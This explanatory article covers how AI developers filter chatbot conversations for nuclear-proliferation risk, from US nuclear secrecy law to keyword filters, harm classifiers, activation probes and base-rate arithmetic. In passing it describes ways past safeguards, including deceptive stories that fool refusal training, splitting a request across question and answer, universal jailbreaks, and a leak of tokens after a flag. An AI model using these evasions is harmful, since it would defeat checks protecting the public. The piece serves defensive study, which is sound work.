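# Classifiers against AI-assisted nuclear proliferation, and the limits of filtering by keyword and topic

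## Nuclear knowledge, secrecy and the reasons for filtering

Companies that offer AI chatbots run automated filters over the conversations, partly to catch requests that could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast quantity of text that answers questions in prose. Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the materials and knowledge to make them, to states or groups that lack them. A model contributes to proliferation only if it gives a would-be weapon maker help that libraries, search engines and colleagues don't already give. People in the field call this extra help uplift.

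Nuclear weapons knowledge is hard to filter because physics students, reactor engineers and hospital physicists also have to learn much of what a weapon designer must learn first. The US government has spent eighty years trying to separate out the rest.

### One body of physics

Reactors and nuclear weapons both use fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus by neutrons, which releases a great deal of energy. News of fission first spread through ordinary academic channels. In January 1939, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton, Einstein, and the Bomb*, the Belgian theoretician Leon Rosenfeld told a physics journal club at Princeton what Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had just observed in Germany, and John Wheeler and Niels Bohr soon wrote a paper on the mechanism. A nucleus that splits releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Reactors hold this chain reaction steady,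 while weapons let it grow uncontrolled. Hospitals image and treat patients with radioactive isotopes (variants of an element that differ in mass), many of which are made in reactors. Enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that fissions most readily, produces fuel for power stations and, if carried further, material for bombs. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and harmful ends.

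The Atomic Energy Act governs nuclear technology in the United States. In one clause, Congress ordered both the spread of unclassified nuclear science and the control of secret nuclear data, to encourage "scientific and industrial progress" (text from govinfo, the US government's publishing site).

Two lists in the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?* are the closest thing to a public guide to which nuclear information is secret. Department of Energy officials start from these lists when they decide what to classify. They presume that information about basic science, medicine, civilian power reactors, the everyday properties of uranium and plutonium, and the generic effects of nuclear explosions is open, and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are secret.

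Some subjects appear on both lists. General descriptions and theory of how plants produce nuclear material are presumed open, while details of the critical steps or components in the same processes are presumed secret. An open text and a secret one can therefore share most of their vocabulary and differ mainly in how specific they are. Officials may depart from these presumptions in a particular case.

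### Two designs from open sources

In the 1960s Livermore, one of the American weapons laboratories, tried to find out how far a newcomer could get using only open literature. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified government records, has released redacted documents from the project. It was called the Nth Country Experiment because France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts worried about how many more countries would follow.

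In the spring of 1964 the laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They had to produce a credible weapon design from unclassified sources, with computer support for the calculations. The committee overseeing the project communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody who knew the answer could give part of it away by looking surprised.

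By the spring of 1967 they had a design that they considered credible without a test. They didn't hear whether it would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore. According to Dobson, the veteran weapons designer James Frank then told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

This result is easy to overstate. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and the laboratory had picked them for independent research. They also produced only a design on paper. In an appendix to their report, they estimated that a reactor and processing plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million at the prices of the time, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people.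 Another limit is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and from working beside others, which is hard to convey in writing. Frank thought that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding than to transfer a few facts or even blueprints. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) as the most significant barrier to proliferation.

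In 1976, nine years after Livermore's physicists finished, a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips did similar work for a term paper. According to Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Phillips needed a good grade in a seminar on disarmament and arms control with Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson, so he wrote about how to build an atomic bomb, relying almost entirely on public sources. The paper got an A. Phillips had no plutonium, and people on campus argued for months over whether his bomb would go off. When the French and the Pakistanis asked for copies of the paper, he politely refused.

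This is much weaker evidence about weapon design than the Livermore project, where professional designers examined the result, but it's better evidence about searching for information. Briefly's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge* reprints a comment on the paper, apparently Dyson's, that the frightening part was the account of how Phillips had found his information. The speaker got "the shivers" from how quickly and easily a twenty-year-old could collect it. Phillips himself hoped that his paper would push the government to guard its plutonium more closely.

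By most accounts, the government classified the paper. Time reported that it did so even though every source he used was public.

### Secret from birth

Information normally becomes a state secret only when an official decides to classify it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, explain that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 reverses this for one category, Restricted Data. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of the special materials that go into them, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or moved them to another category. Such information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, however they came by it, so even a student's summary of library books could qualify. Lawyers call this the "born secret" or "born classified" rule. Anyone who passes the information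 on with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that somebody will use it to do so, risks prison.

The rule began as a wartime habit in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. All atomic-energy information within the Project was born classified, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, and Congress carried the Project's controls over into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to D'Agostino's (2021) interview with the historian Alex Wellerstein, the reasoning was that the bomb seemed so singular a threat that keeping it secret required its own legal construct.

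The best-known court test came in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the workings of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written it after interviewing scientists and Department of Energy employees. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government conceded that the science was in the public domain but located the danger in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Its lawyers added, in a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, that even Morland's original work would be Restricted Data. The judge granted a preliminary injunction. *U.S. v. The Progressive* reproduces his reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". The government ultimately lost the wider legal fight.

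A preliminary order from one trial judge is weak support for such a broad rule, and Zhang and Henderson note that it doesn't bind other courts. The case may not even have tested the rule's most surprising part, its coverage of new inventions by outsiders. The newsletter Secrecy News places the Morland affair among disputes over information that the government had already produced and classified. Clearer examples of private work becoming secret come from industry. In 2001 the Department of Energy announced in its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* that parts of a laser enrichment method, which an Australian company had been developing since 1992, were now Restricted Data. The owners didn't contest the decision.

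In practice, officials have also hedged the rule about. Public-interest groups had objected to the whole idea of privately generated Restricted Data, and in 1998, as Secrecy News (2001) reported, the department reserved the power to classify such information to the Secretary of Energy and the Deputy Secretary, who must act in writing and give public notice. That limit survives in the current regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Officials who rule on new information must also weigh whether it is already widely known and what it is worth to education and public discussion, and if they are left with significant doubt they may not classify it. (The regulation now has an expiry date. Under the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless significant objections came in, it lapses after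 five years if the Secretary doesn't extend it. The Act itself would stay.)

Two other parts of the regulation matter to anyone building a filter. A leak doesn't automatically make information legally public, even if it is already on the internet. And people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm that something in the open literature is secret, or even that it is accurate, because the confirmation would itself be a leak. When the department's reviewers released the Livermore reports, they were cautious enough to black out the list of *unclassified* publications that the physicists had used. A developer outside this system therefore can't obtain a list of what to block. This partly explains why Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its 2025 nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency.

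### What a language model might add

Morland and Phillips found scattered public facts, saw which ones belonged together and wrote the result down, and the government reacted to what they had assembled. Language models make this assembly easy. A model can draw on thousands of documents within seconds, explain a hard passage at the reader's level and point out mistakes in a person's reasoning. Livermore's managers withheld that last kind of help from their physicists when they insisted on written messages. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls this capacity "knowledge substitution" and predicts that it will speed up the technologies that enable proliferation.

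WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan* gives the blunt reply that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea got its bomb without a chatbot. This seems right for a state with money and patience, and the Livermore result supports it, since three young physicists had the design problem in hand by 1967 and the expensive part was the plutonium. The matter is less clear for smaller groups. Selden, looking back after the attacks of September 2001, thought that terrorists could build a weapon if they were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. A model might supply some of that expertise, though not the plutonium, and how far it can replace hands-on skill is an empirical question on which most of the government's findings are not public. Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration test its models in 2024 but did not disclose the results, according to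 Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

Developers also have a legal motive to filter. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model which assembles weapon instructions from public sources may well be communicating Restricted Data, just as Morland was, and that a company which has publicly warned of nuclear risks will struggle to claim it had no reason to expect harm. They suggest that if a working filter stops the secret from coming out, perhaps only the blocked answer is "born secret". A developer that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download has no such control, and the weights themselves might be secret. This argument is an analogy from a single disputed case. Zhang and Henderson also doubt that restricting information is still the right tool, and suggest that governments look further downstream.

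### Why filters look for the subject

A popular chatbot handles far more conversations than any company could hire people to review. A developer that decides to filter them therefore needs software to make the first pass, using either a keyword list or a trained model.

Developers want the software to detect bad intent, but the text of a conversation usually does not reveal it. A student revising for an exam, a journalist, an arms inspector and a weapon maker may all ask how enrichment works in the same words, and the weapon maker has every reason to pose as the student. Screening by subject is easier, because a program can recognise that a conversation concerns enrichment without knowing anything about the person asking. However, nearly everyone who asks about a dual-use subject is harmless, so most of the people flagged will be too. A developer can narrow the target by considering how specific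 a request is, or whether it seeks help with a weapon, but the software must then make judgements that trained officials hesitate over even with classification guides.

Four numbers describe how well a filter does. Take 100 invented conversations, of which 10 are concerning and 90 harmless.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
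| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of concerning conversations that the filter flags (8 of 10, or 80%). A false positive is a harmless conversation that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations flagged (9 of 90, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are concerning (8 of 17, or about 47%). The base rate is the share of all conversations that are concerning (10 of 100, or 10%).

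The detection rate and the false-positive rate describe the filter on a given kind of conversation. Precision depends on the traffic too. With detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

It would be alarming if 10% of real conversations were concerning. If one in 100,000 were, the same filter would still catch 80% of them, but only about one flag in 12,500 would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 0.1% would raise that share to roughly one in 126.

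Most trained filters score each conversation and flag those above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless conversations but also lets through more of the concerning ones. Developers can check the effect on precision by reading a sample of the flagged conversations. The detection rate is harder to measure because the missed conversations are among the unflagged ones, which nobody reads. Developers usually have to estimate it from test conversations they have already labeled.

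## How keyword filters, topic classifiers and refusal training work

Developers use three mechanisms to stop a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon. A keyword filter searches text for words on a list. A classifier is a separate model trained to score text by its subject or by the harm it could do. Refusal training changes the model that answers the user, so that it declines some requests. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (which makes the Grok models) use classifiers in addition to refusal training.

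To see how these methods differ, suppose a student writes, "My homework says a reactor is critical when each fission causes exactly one more. Why doesn't the chain reaction run away?" Any introductory textbook explains that the surplus neutrons escape or other materials absorb them.

### Matching words

A keyword filter consists of a list, a matching rule and an action. Suppose the list contains "critical mass", "chain reaction" and "nuclear weapon". The software usually converts the message to lower case and strips the punctuation, then searches it for each entry. An entry can be a pattern that covers both "weapon" and "weapons", and a stricter rule might require two entries to occur close together. The student's message contains "chain reaction", so the filter triggers the action its designer chose, such as refusing, showing a warning or saving a copy for someone to read.

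A keyword filter needs almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same text. Anyone with the keyword list can also see exactly why the filter flagged a text, which is hard to do with a trained model.

A keyword filter can block harmless text because words have more than one use. Sociologists write about critical mass, and schools offer enrichment classes. Someone can also describe a thing at length without using any of the words on the list. A longer list catches more of the text the developer wants to block, but it also blocks more of everything else. Since officials won't say which nuclear details are secret, the developer has to build the list from public vocabulary, which is mostly textbook vocabulary.

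### Scoring the subject or the harm

A classifier replaces the list with a model that has learned from labeled examples. It turns the message into a single number *z*, called a logit, and a standard formula squeezes that number into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95, and a logit of −4 gives about 0.02. The classifier fires if the score is above the threshold.

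What the score means depends on the labels. If the people preparing the training examples marked each text as being about nuclear technology or not, the result is a topic classifier, and the student's message might score 0.98. If they marked each text as seeking or giving help with a weapon, or not, the result is a harm classifier, and the same message might score 0.02. (I.e., both classifiers are right about the student, and they still give opposite results.)

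The title of the United Nations University explainer *From 'Catching Bad Words' to 'Understanding Bad Intent'* describes the move from keyword lists to classifiers, but it slightly overstates what classifiers can do, since they can't detect intent either. A harm classifier is trained to recognize text that asks for or supplies help with weapons, so unlike a topic classifier, it can take account of how specific and practical a passage is. But a weapon maker who asks the same question as a student gets the same low score.

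A small, fast model is enough for a topic classifier, but a harm classifier needs more careful labeling and usually a larger model. Developers therefore often select conversations with a broad check that uses little compute, then examine them with a narrower check that uses more.

### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, the developer trains the answering model itself on examples of good behaviour, with no separate score or threshold. The model then either answers, as it does when the student asks about reactors, or declines. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the examples for Grok 4.1 were demonstrations of appropriate responses to both harmless and harmful queries. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, calls the company's newer method "safe-completions". OpenAI scores this behaviour by checking whether the reply itself stays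 within policy, so a model can do well by giving the harmless part of an answer and leaving out the rest.

Refusal training needs no second model at run time, and a developer can later change what the model refuses. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, with a stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on in risky situations. It loosened the boundary in GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), this model uses Astra's weights with no extra training data or fine-tuning, and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, it refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. With refusals counted as wrong answers, it scored 78.3% and Astra scored 63.3%. This is one company's test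 in one field, but it gives some idea of how much knowledge refusals can withhold from a legitimate user.

The weakness of refusal training is that the same model judges the request and writes the answer. If someone gets the model to misjudge a forbidden request as innocent, no separate check stops it from answering.

A false story that gets a model to answer a harmful request won't necessarily get past a separate classifier. This is especially true if the classifier checks the answer, because an answer that would help someone make a weapon has to contain the useful information, whatever prompt produced it. The user therefore has to get past both the model's refusal training and the classifier.

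How much a classifier adds to refusal training depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If both learned from the same examples, one trick may defeat both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company therefore trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. Anthropic built its 2025 prototype classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. That sounds less independent, although the classifiers had gone through their own training.

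The table below shows how each of the three mechanisms should handle five messages when it works as designed, not the results of a test. The keyword filter uses the short list given earlier, and the two types of classifier have separate columns.

| Message | Keyword filter | Topic classifier (nuclear) | Harm classifier | Refusal-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When does a protest movement reach critical mass?" | Flags "critical mass" | Passes | Passes | Answers |
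| The student's question about the reactor | Flags "chain reaction" | Flags | Passes | Answers |
| "Why do hospitals use technetium for bone scans?" | Passes | Flags, if the subject includes nuclear medicine | Passes | Answers |
| "Which countries signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons?" | Flags "nuclear weapon" | Flags | Passes | Answers |
| [asks for help making a weapon] | Depends on the wording | Flags, if the weapon is nuclear | Flags | Declines, unless deceived |

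The first four messages are harmless, but the keyword filter flags three of them, and so does a topic classifier that covers nuclear medicine. The topic classifier is correct by its own labels, since all three messages are about nuclear matters. It can be perfectly accurate by those labels and still have a very high false-positive rate when used to detect harmful messages, and more training on the same labels won't help.

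### Anthropic's written rules

Anthropic's 2025 system tries to learn the boundary between harmful and harmless content directly, starting from rules in ordinary English. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls these rules a constitution. They list categories of content to block and to allow. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the harmless list includes common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The harmless list is essential for reducing needless refusals because it gives the classifier harmless chemistry to learn from. A constitution for nuclear content could list homework questions about reactors as harmless.

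Anthropic then needed thousands of labeled conversations, and it had a language model write them. The steps were roughly as follows:

1. A "helpful-only" model, meaning one without training to refuse, wrote queries covering all the categories, and then both harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model removed any refusals that had crept in.
3. Software multiplied the examples by translating and rewording them and by adding known styles of attack. Another model invented new attacks for the training set.
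4. Anthropic mixed in harmless material collected from contractors, so that the classifiers also saw ordinary text.

To change a category, the developer edits the rule and generates new examples. This is faster than asking experts to label a new collection by hand, and the experts don't have to write out dangerous answers. The disadvantage is that the classifier is trained on generated conversations but used on real ones, and real students may write differently from the students in the generated examples.

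This process produced two classifiers. The input classifier checks what the user sends, including attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to a filter. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it.

Judging an unfinished answer takes some care. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and users expect to see them as they appear. The output classifier therefore gives a new score at every token. Its training labels cover only complete answers, with *y* = 1 for harmful and *y* = 0 for harmless. So for an answer of *T* tokens, Sharma and colleagues penalised the classifier for its error at every point along the way:

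loss = *λ* × (ordinary language-modelling loss) + the sum, for *t* from 1 to *T*, of the error between *y* and the score after *t* tokens.

The factor *λ* sets how much weight training gives to preserving the classifier's general language ability. Later in training, the highest score so far replaces the score at each token. This matches how the system works in use, where one score above the threshold ends the answer and a later low score can't restart it.

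They tried many combinations of thresholds for the two improved classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A stricter developer could use the same classifiers with other limits. Larger classifiers and more training data also improved detection at a given false-positive rate, but larger classifiers cost more to run.

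In this case, the classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, used to safeguard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They increased the computing needed to run the larger model by 23.7%. That increase applies to every user's requests, including those of the great majority who never mention chemistry.

### One classifier for both sides of the conversation

Anthropic's later tests found that a user could exploit a gap between the two classifiers by spreading the meaning across the question and the answer so that neither looked harmful alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that closed much of this gap. It judges the user's message first, then keeps judging the answer together with the conversation that produced it as the model writes.

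The older arrangement used a very small model to monitor the output. The new one needed a Haiku-sized model, which made the filtering about 50% more expensive.

The next step was a cascade. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to an expensive one, which makes the decision. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a case to a manager. The cheap classifier can afford to be jumpy, because a false alarm costs a little computing and the user never sees it. If the screen costs *c*₁ per exchange, the expensive classifier costs *c*₂, and a fraction *e* of exchanges go on to the expensive one, then

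average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In the first version, the screen used about a third as much compute as the second classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore around 0.43 *c*₂. The screen accounted for about 77% of that, so any further saving had to come from the screen.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the screen with a probe. When a language model processes a token, it computes a long series of internal numbers called activations and normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a logit. This takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the paper estimates that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about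 8 billion.

A probe this simple tends to react to a single odd word, so they averaged the logit over 16 tokens during training. They also weighted the error at each position in proportion to e^*z̄*, where *z̄* is the averaged logit there. This helps when two answers begin with the same harmless sentence before one turns harmful. Because the labels describe whole exchanges, ordinary training would teach the probe to score that shared sentence 0.5. With the weighting, if the opening has a logit of −3 and the harmful passage has one of +3, the opening receives about 0.25% of the weight, so the probe can score it as harmless with almost no penalty. The weighting also heavily penalizes a confident alarm in a harmless answer, which is useful when a single alarm can cut an answer short.

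The probe came close to the Haiku-sized classifier at spotting harmful exchanges in a stored set of attacks. But it also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it block anything alone. In the finished system it only escalates, and the decision then rests on a weighted mix of the two logits:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

As an invented example, suppose the probe gives the student's message a logit of 1 and the classifier gives it −4. The combined logit is −1.25, or a score of about 0.22, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the student gets an answer. Combining the two helps because the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes. Anthropic also argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate the model's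 activations than the text it writes.

For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so more than 99 in 100 escalated exchanges would have gone through without the user noticing anything. With a probe that uses almost no compute, the average compute is about 0.055 *c*₂, an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

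The headline saving is 40-fold, and it's easy to misread. Cunningham and colleagues give these relative costs, with the older pair of classifiers set at 100:

| System | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 |

The 40-fold saving in compute compares the last row with the exchange classifier, an intermediate Anthropic design that uses more compute than the older pair. Compared with the older pair, the saving is about 29-fold, which is probably the more useful figure for a developer that already runs filters of that kind. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives a figure of 5.4-fold because it presents the cascade without probes as the finished system.

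Anthropic puts the final overhead at roughly 1% of computing on Claude Opus 4 traffic. This isn't strictly comparable with the 2025 figure of 23.7%, because the same filter adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more computing. Still, the extra computing is mostly no longer a reason to avoid running a harm classifier on all traffic.

The rules for the 2026 classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method therefore applies directly to nuclear content, but the results combine all four areas and don't show how well it handles nuclear questions.

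### OpenAI's monitor and xAI's input filters

OpenAI also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, but its first check looks for a topic. Cunningham and colleagues note this difference, as their own first check looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, which describes the system as of September 2026, a fast topic classifier scans every conversation for content related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. OpenAI runs more than one version of this classifier, including some that read the model's activations, and if any of them flags the content, it goes to the second check.

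The content then goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to identify where, if anywhere, a response falls in OpenAI's written classification of threats. The monitor blocks responses in high-risk categories. A question about an ordinary virus would trigger the topic classifier but should then pass the reasoner. The monitor also blocks some help that isn't plainly for a weapon, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

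For some higher-risk uses, classifiers also monitor Astra's activations as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check reviews the answer, which then resumes or ends. OpenAI has to train these classifiers afresh for each model because activation patterns differ between models. It first used them with GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reported at the time that a more capable model might review paused requests, and that legitimate users could expect some blocks and delays during the preview.

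OpenAI tests the monitor on deliberately hard cases, including borderline ones from real traffic, and reports that the reasoner does about as well as it did for GPT-5.5. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, sent harmful and harmless biology requests to the safeguarded version of Astra. The system blocked 82.9% of the harmful requests (the detection rate) and 4.7% of the harmless ones (the false-positive rate), compared with 66.2% and 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. These figures don't measure the monitor alone, because SecureBio also counted the model's own refusals as blocks, including vague replies that didn't really answer. Harmless requests written for a biosecurity test are also presumably closer to the line than most people's questions, so the 4.7% shouldn't be applied to ordinary traffic.

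This monitor doesn't look for nuclear technology. OpenAI built it for the areas it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated that family of models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. A nuclear version of the monitor would need its own topic classifier and its own classification of threats, and writing that classification would run into the secrecy rules.

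The published account of xAI's system is much shorter. A draft policy from xAI (2025) listed refusal training and input and output filters as separate safeguards the company might use. The filters would apply to questions about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. By Grok 4.1, xAI had input filters that rejected particular classes of request, such as those about biological and chemical weapons. The company trained them on invented and real conversations, and used Grok to generate attacks on them. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the filter rejects almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Direct requests are the easy ones to catch, and xAI says it wants to make the filter more robust.

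An input filter saves the cost of writing an answer that the company would only have to block. But it has to decide before there is an answer to look at, so it loses the main advantage of a separate check, which is that the help has to show up in the output. The published examples don't mention nuclear requests either, although xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) counts nuclear threats among the risks of misuse. (They are only examples, so the filters may well cover more.)

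### After a flag

A classifier produces a number, and other software has to act on it, most simply by blocking the message or cutting off the answer. This step can fail even when the classifier works correctly. While outsiders were attacking Anthropic's 2025 prototype, a bug in the surrounding software let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

The system can also take milder actions. It can pause the answer for a second check, as OpenAI does, so that after a false positive the student waits only briefly. Or it can use fallback, handing the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The student would hardly notice, since a weaker model can explain a chain reaction well, but a researcher with a hard question would notice the difference.

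Other consequences come later and apply to the account. OpenAI may send an account that reaches a set level of risk to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. It can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, restrict what the account can do in biology or cybersecurity, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI may also act on dual-use questions if it sees signs of bad intent or a pattern of escalation.

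Companies have good reason to monitor accounts as well as individual messages. OpenAI reasons that one bad answer matters less than it might seem, because a person trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If a filter caught 80% of concerning messages, and each message's chance of getting through were independent, someone who needed ten answers would get all ten about once in ten million tries. But the chances aren't independent, because a person who finds a trick that works will use it again. This is why developers worry so much about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a protected model to answer most or all forbidden questions. However, a person looking for such a method will usually fail several times first, and a company that tracks accounts can see those failures.

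Harmless users build up flags in the same way. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends a thousand messages has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A topic classifier will flag someone who teaches reactor physics far more often than that. So it makes sense to escalate at a low threshold, block at a higher one, and ban only for a pattern that a person has reviewed.

OpenAI concedes that acting on accounts is "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field. The company may prompt a flagged user to apply for one of its trusted-access programmes, which allow vetted people and organisations more latitude in biology or cybersecurity while monitoring continues. Companies that build products on its models can also attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else who uses the product.

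## What formal argument shows about the limits of content filters

Some limits on content filters follow from arithmetic or logic alone, so they would apply even to a classifier far better than any yet built. Other results seem equally conclusive but depend on assumptions that real systems may not meet.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a chatbot receives one million nuclear-related conversations, of which 1 in 1,000 is concerning, and a harm classifier catches 95% of the concerning ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones. These rates are illustrative. The real base rate isn't public, and the companies may not know it. The classifier catches 950 of the 1,000 concerning conversations and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are concerning, is therefore 950 / (950 + 9,990), or about 8.7%.

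When concerning conversations are rare enough, more than nine in ten of a classifier's flags can be wrong, even if its precision is 99% on a test set with equal numbers of concerning and harmless conversations. For this reason, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, calculates precision at the base rate expected in real use.

Another way to write the precision formula, with detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, is

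odds that a flag is correct = (*d* / *f*) × *b* / (1 − *b*).

The ratio *d*/*f* is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a concerning conversation than a harmless one. Here it is 95, but it would have to be 999 for half the flags to be correct. At a base rate of 1%, it would have to be 99, which *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates for tools that try to predict violence.

Developers gain more precision from reducing false positives than from catching the last few concerning conversations. If the classifier caught all 1,000, precision would rise only to 9.1%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 16%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made the same point about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a site with two break-ins a day among a million log records. Even if the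 software detected every break-in, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. He also thought that most operators would stop trusting a system long before its false alarms outnumbered its real ones, but he based this on studies of power stations and factories because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

A second review stage changes the result a good deal. Suppose a larger model or a person re-examines all 10,940 flagged conversations, confirms 90% of the concerning ones, and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones.

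| Stage | Concerning conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| After a second stage that wrongly confirms 5% | 855 | about 500 | 63% |
| After a second stage that wrongly confirms 20% | 855 | 1,998 | 30% |

The second stage does better mainly because its base rate is 8.7% instead of 0.1%. The last row allows for the possibility that 5% may be optimistic, because the harmless conversations that reach this stage already looked bad to a classifier. Review can't recover the 50 conversations that the first stage missed, and it loses another 95. People reviewing at five minutes a conversation would need about 900 hours.

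Such low precision is tolerable if a flag only triggers a second automated check, but not if it triggers a ban.

Governments have faced this choice with lie detectors. The National Academies (2002) gave the example of an agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a test that catches 80% of spies. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing on polygraph screening estimated that testing 20,000 people would send about 3,000 innocent employees, or 15%, for further review. At that rate, the agency in the example would catch 8 spies and put roughly 1,500 loyal employees under suspicion. Its managers could then stall the careers of many good people or, as the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes, spend heavily on investigations to find the few real threats among them.

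### Choosing the threshold

Base rates show how many false alarms a developer gets for each conversation caught. How many it should accept is a question about costs.

Let *p* be the chance that a conversation with a given score is concerning, *L* the expected loss from letting a concerning conversation through, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the conversation costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, and letting it through costs *p* × *L*. So the developer should flag it when

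*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should flag only conversations that are more likely than not to be concerning. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the developer should flag any conversation with more than about a 0.1% chance of being concerning, and so accept up to 1,000 false alarms for each concerning conversation it catches.

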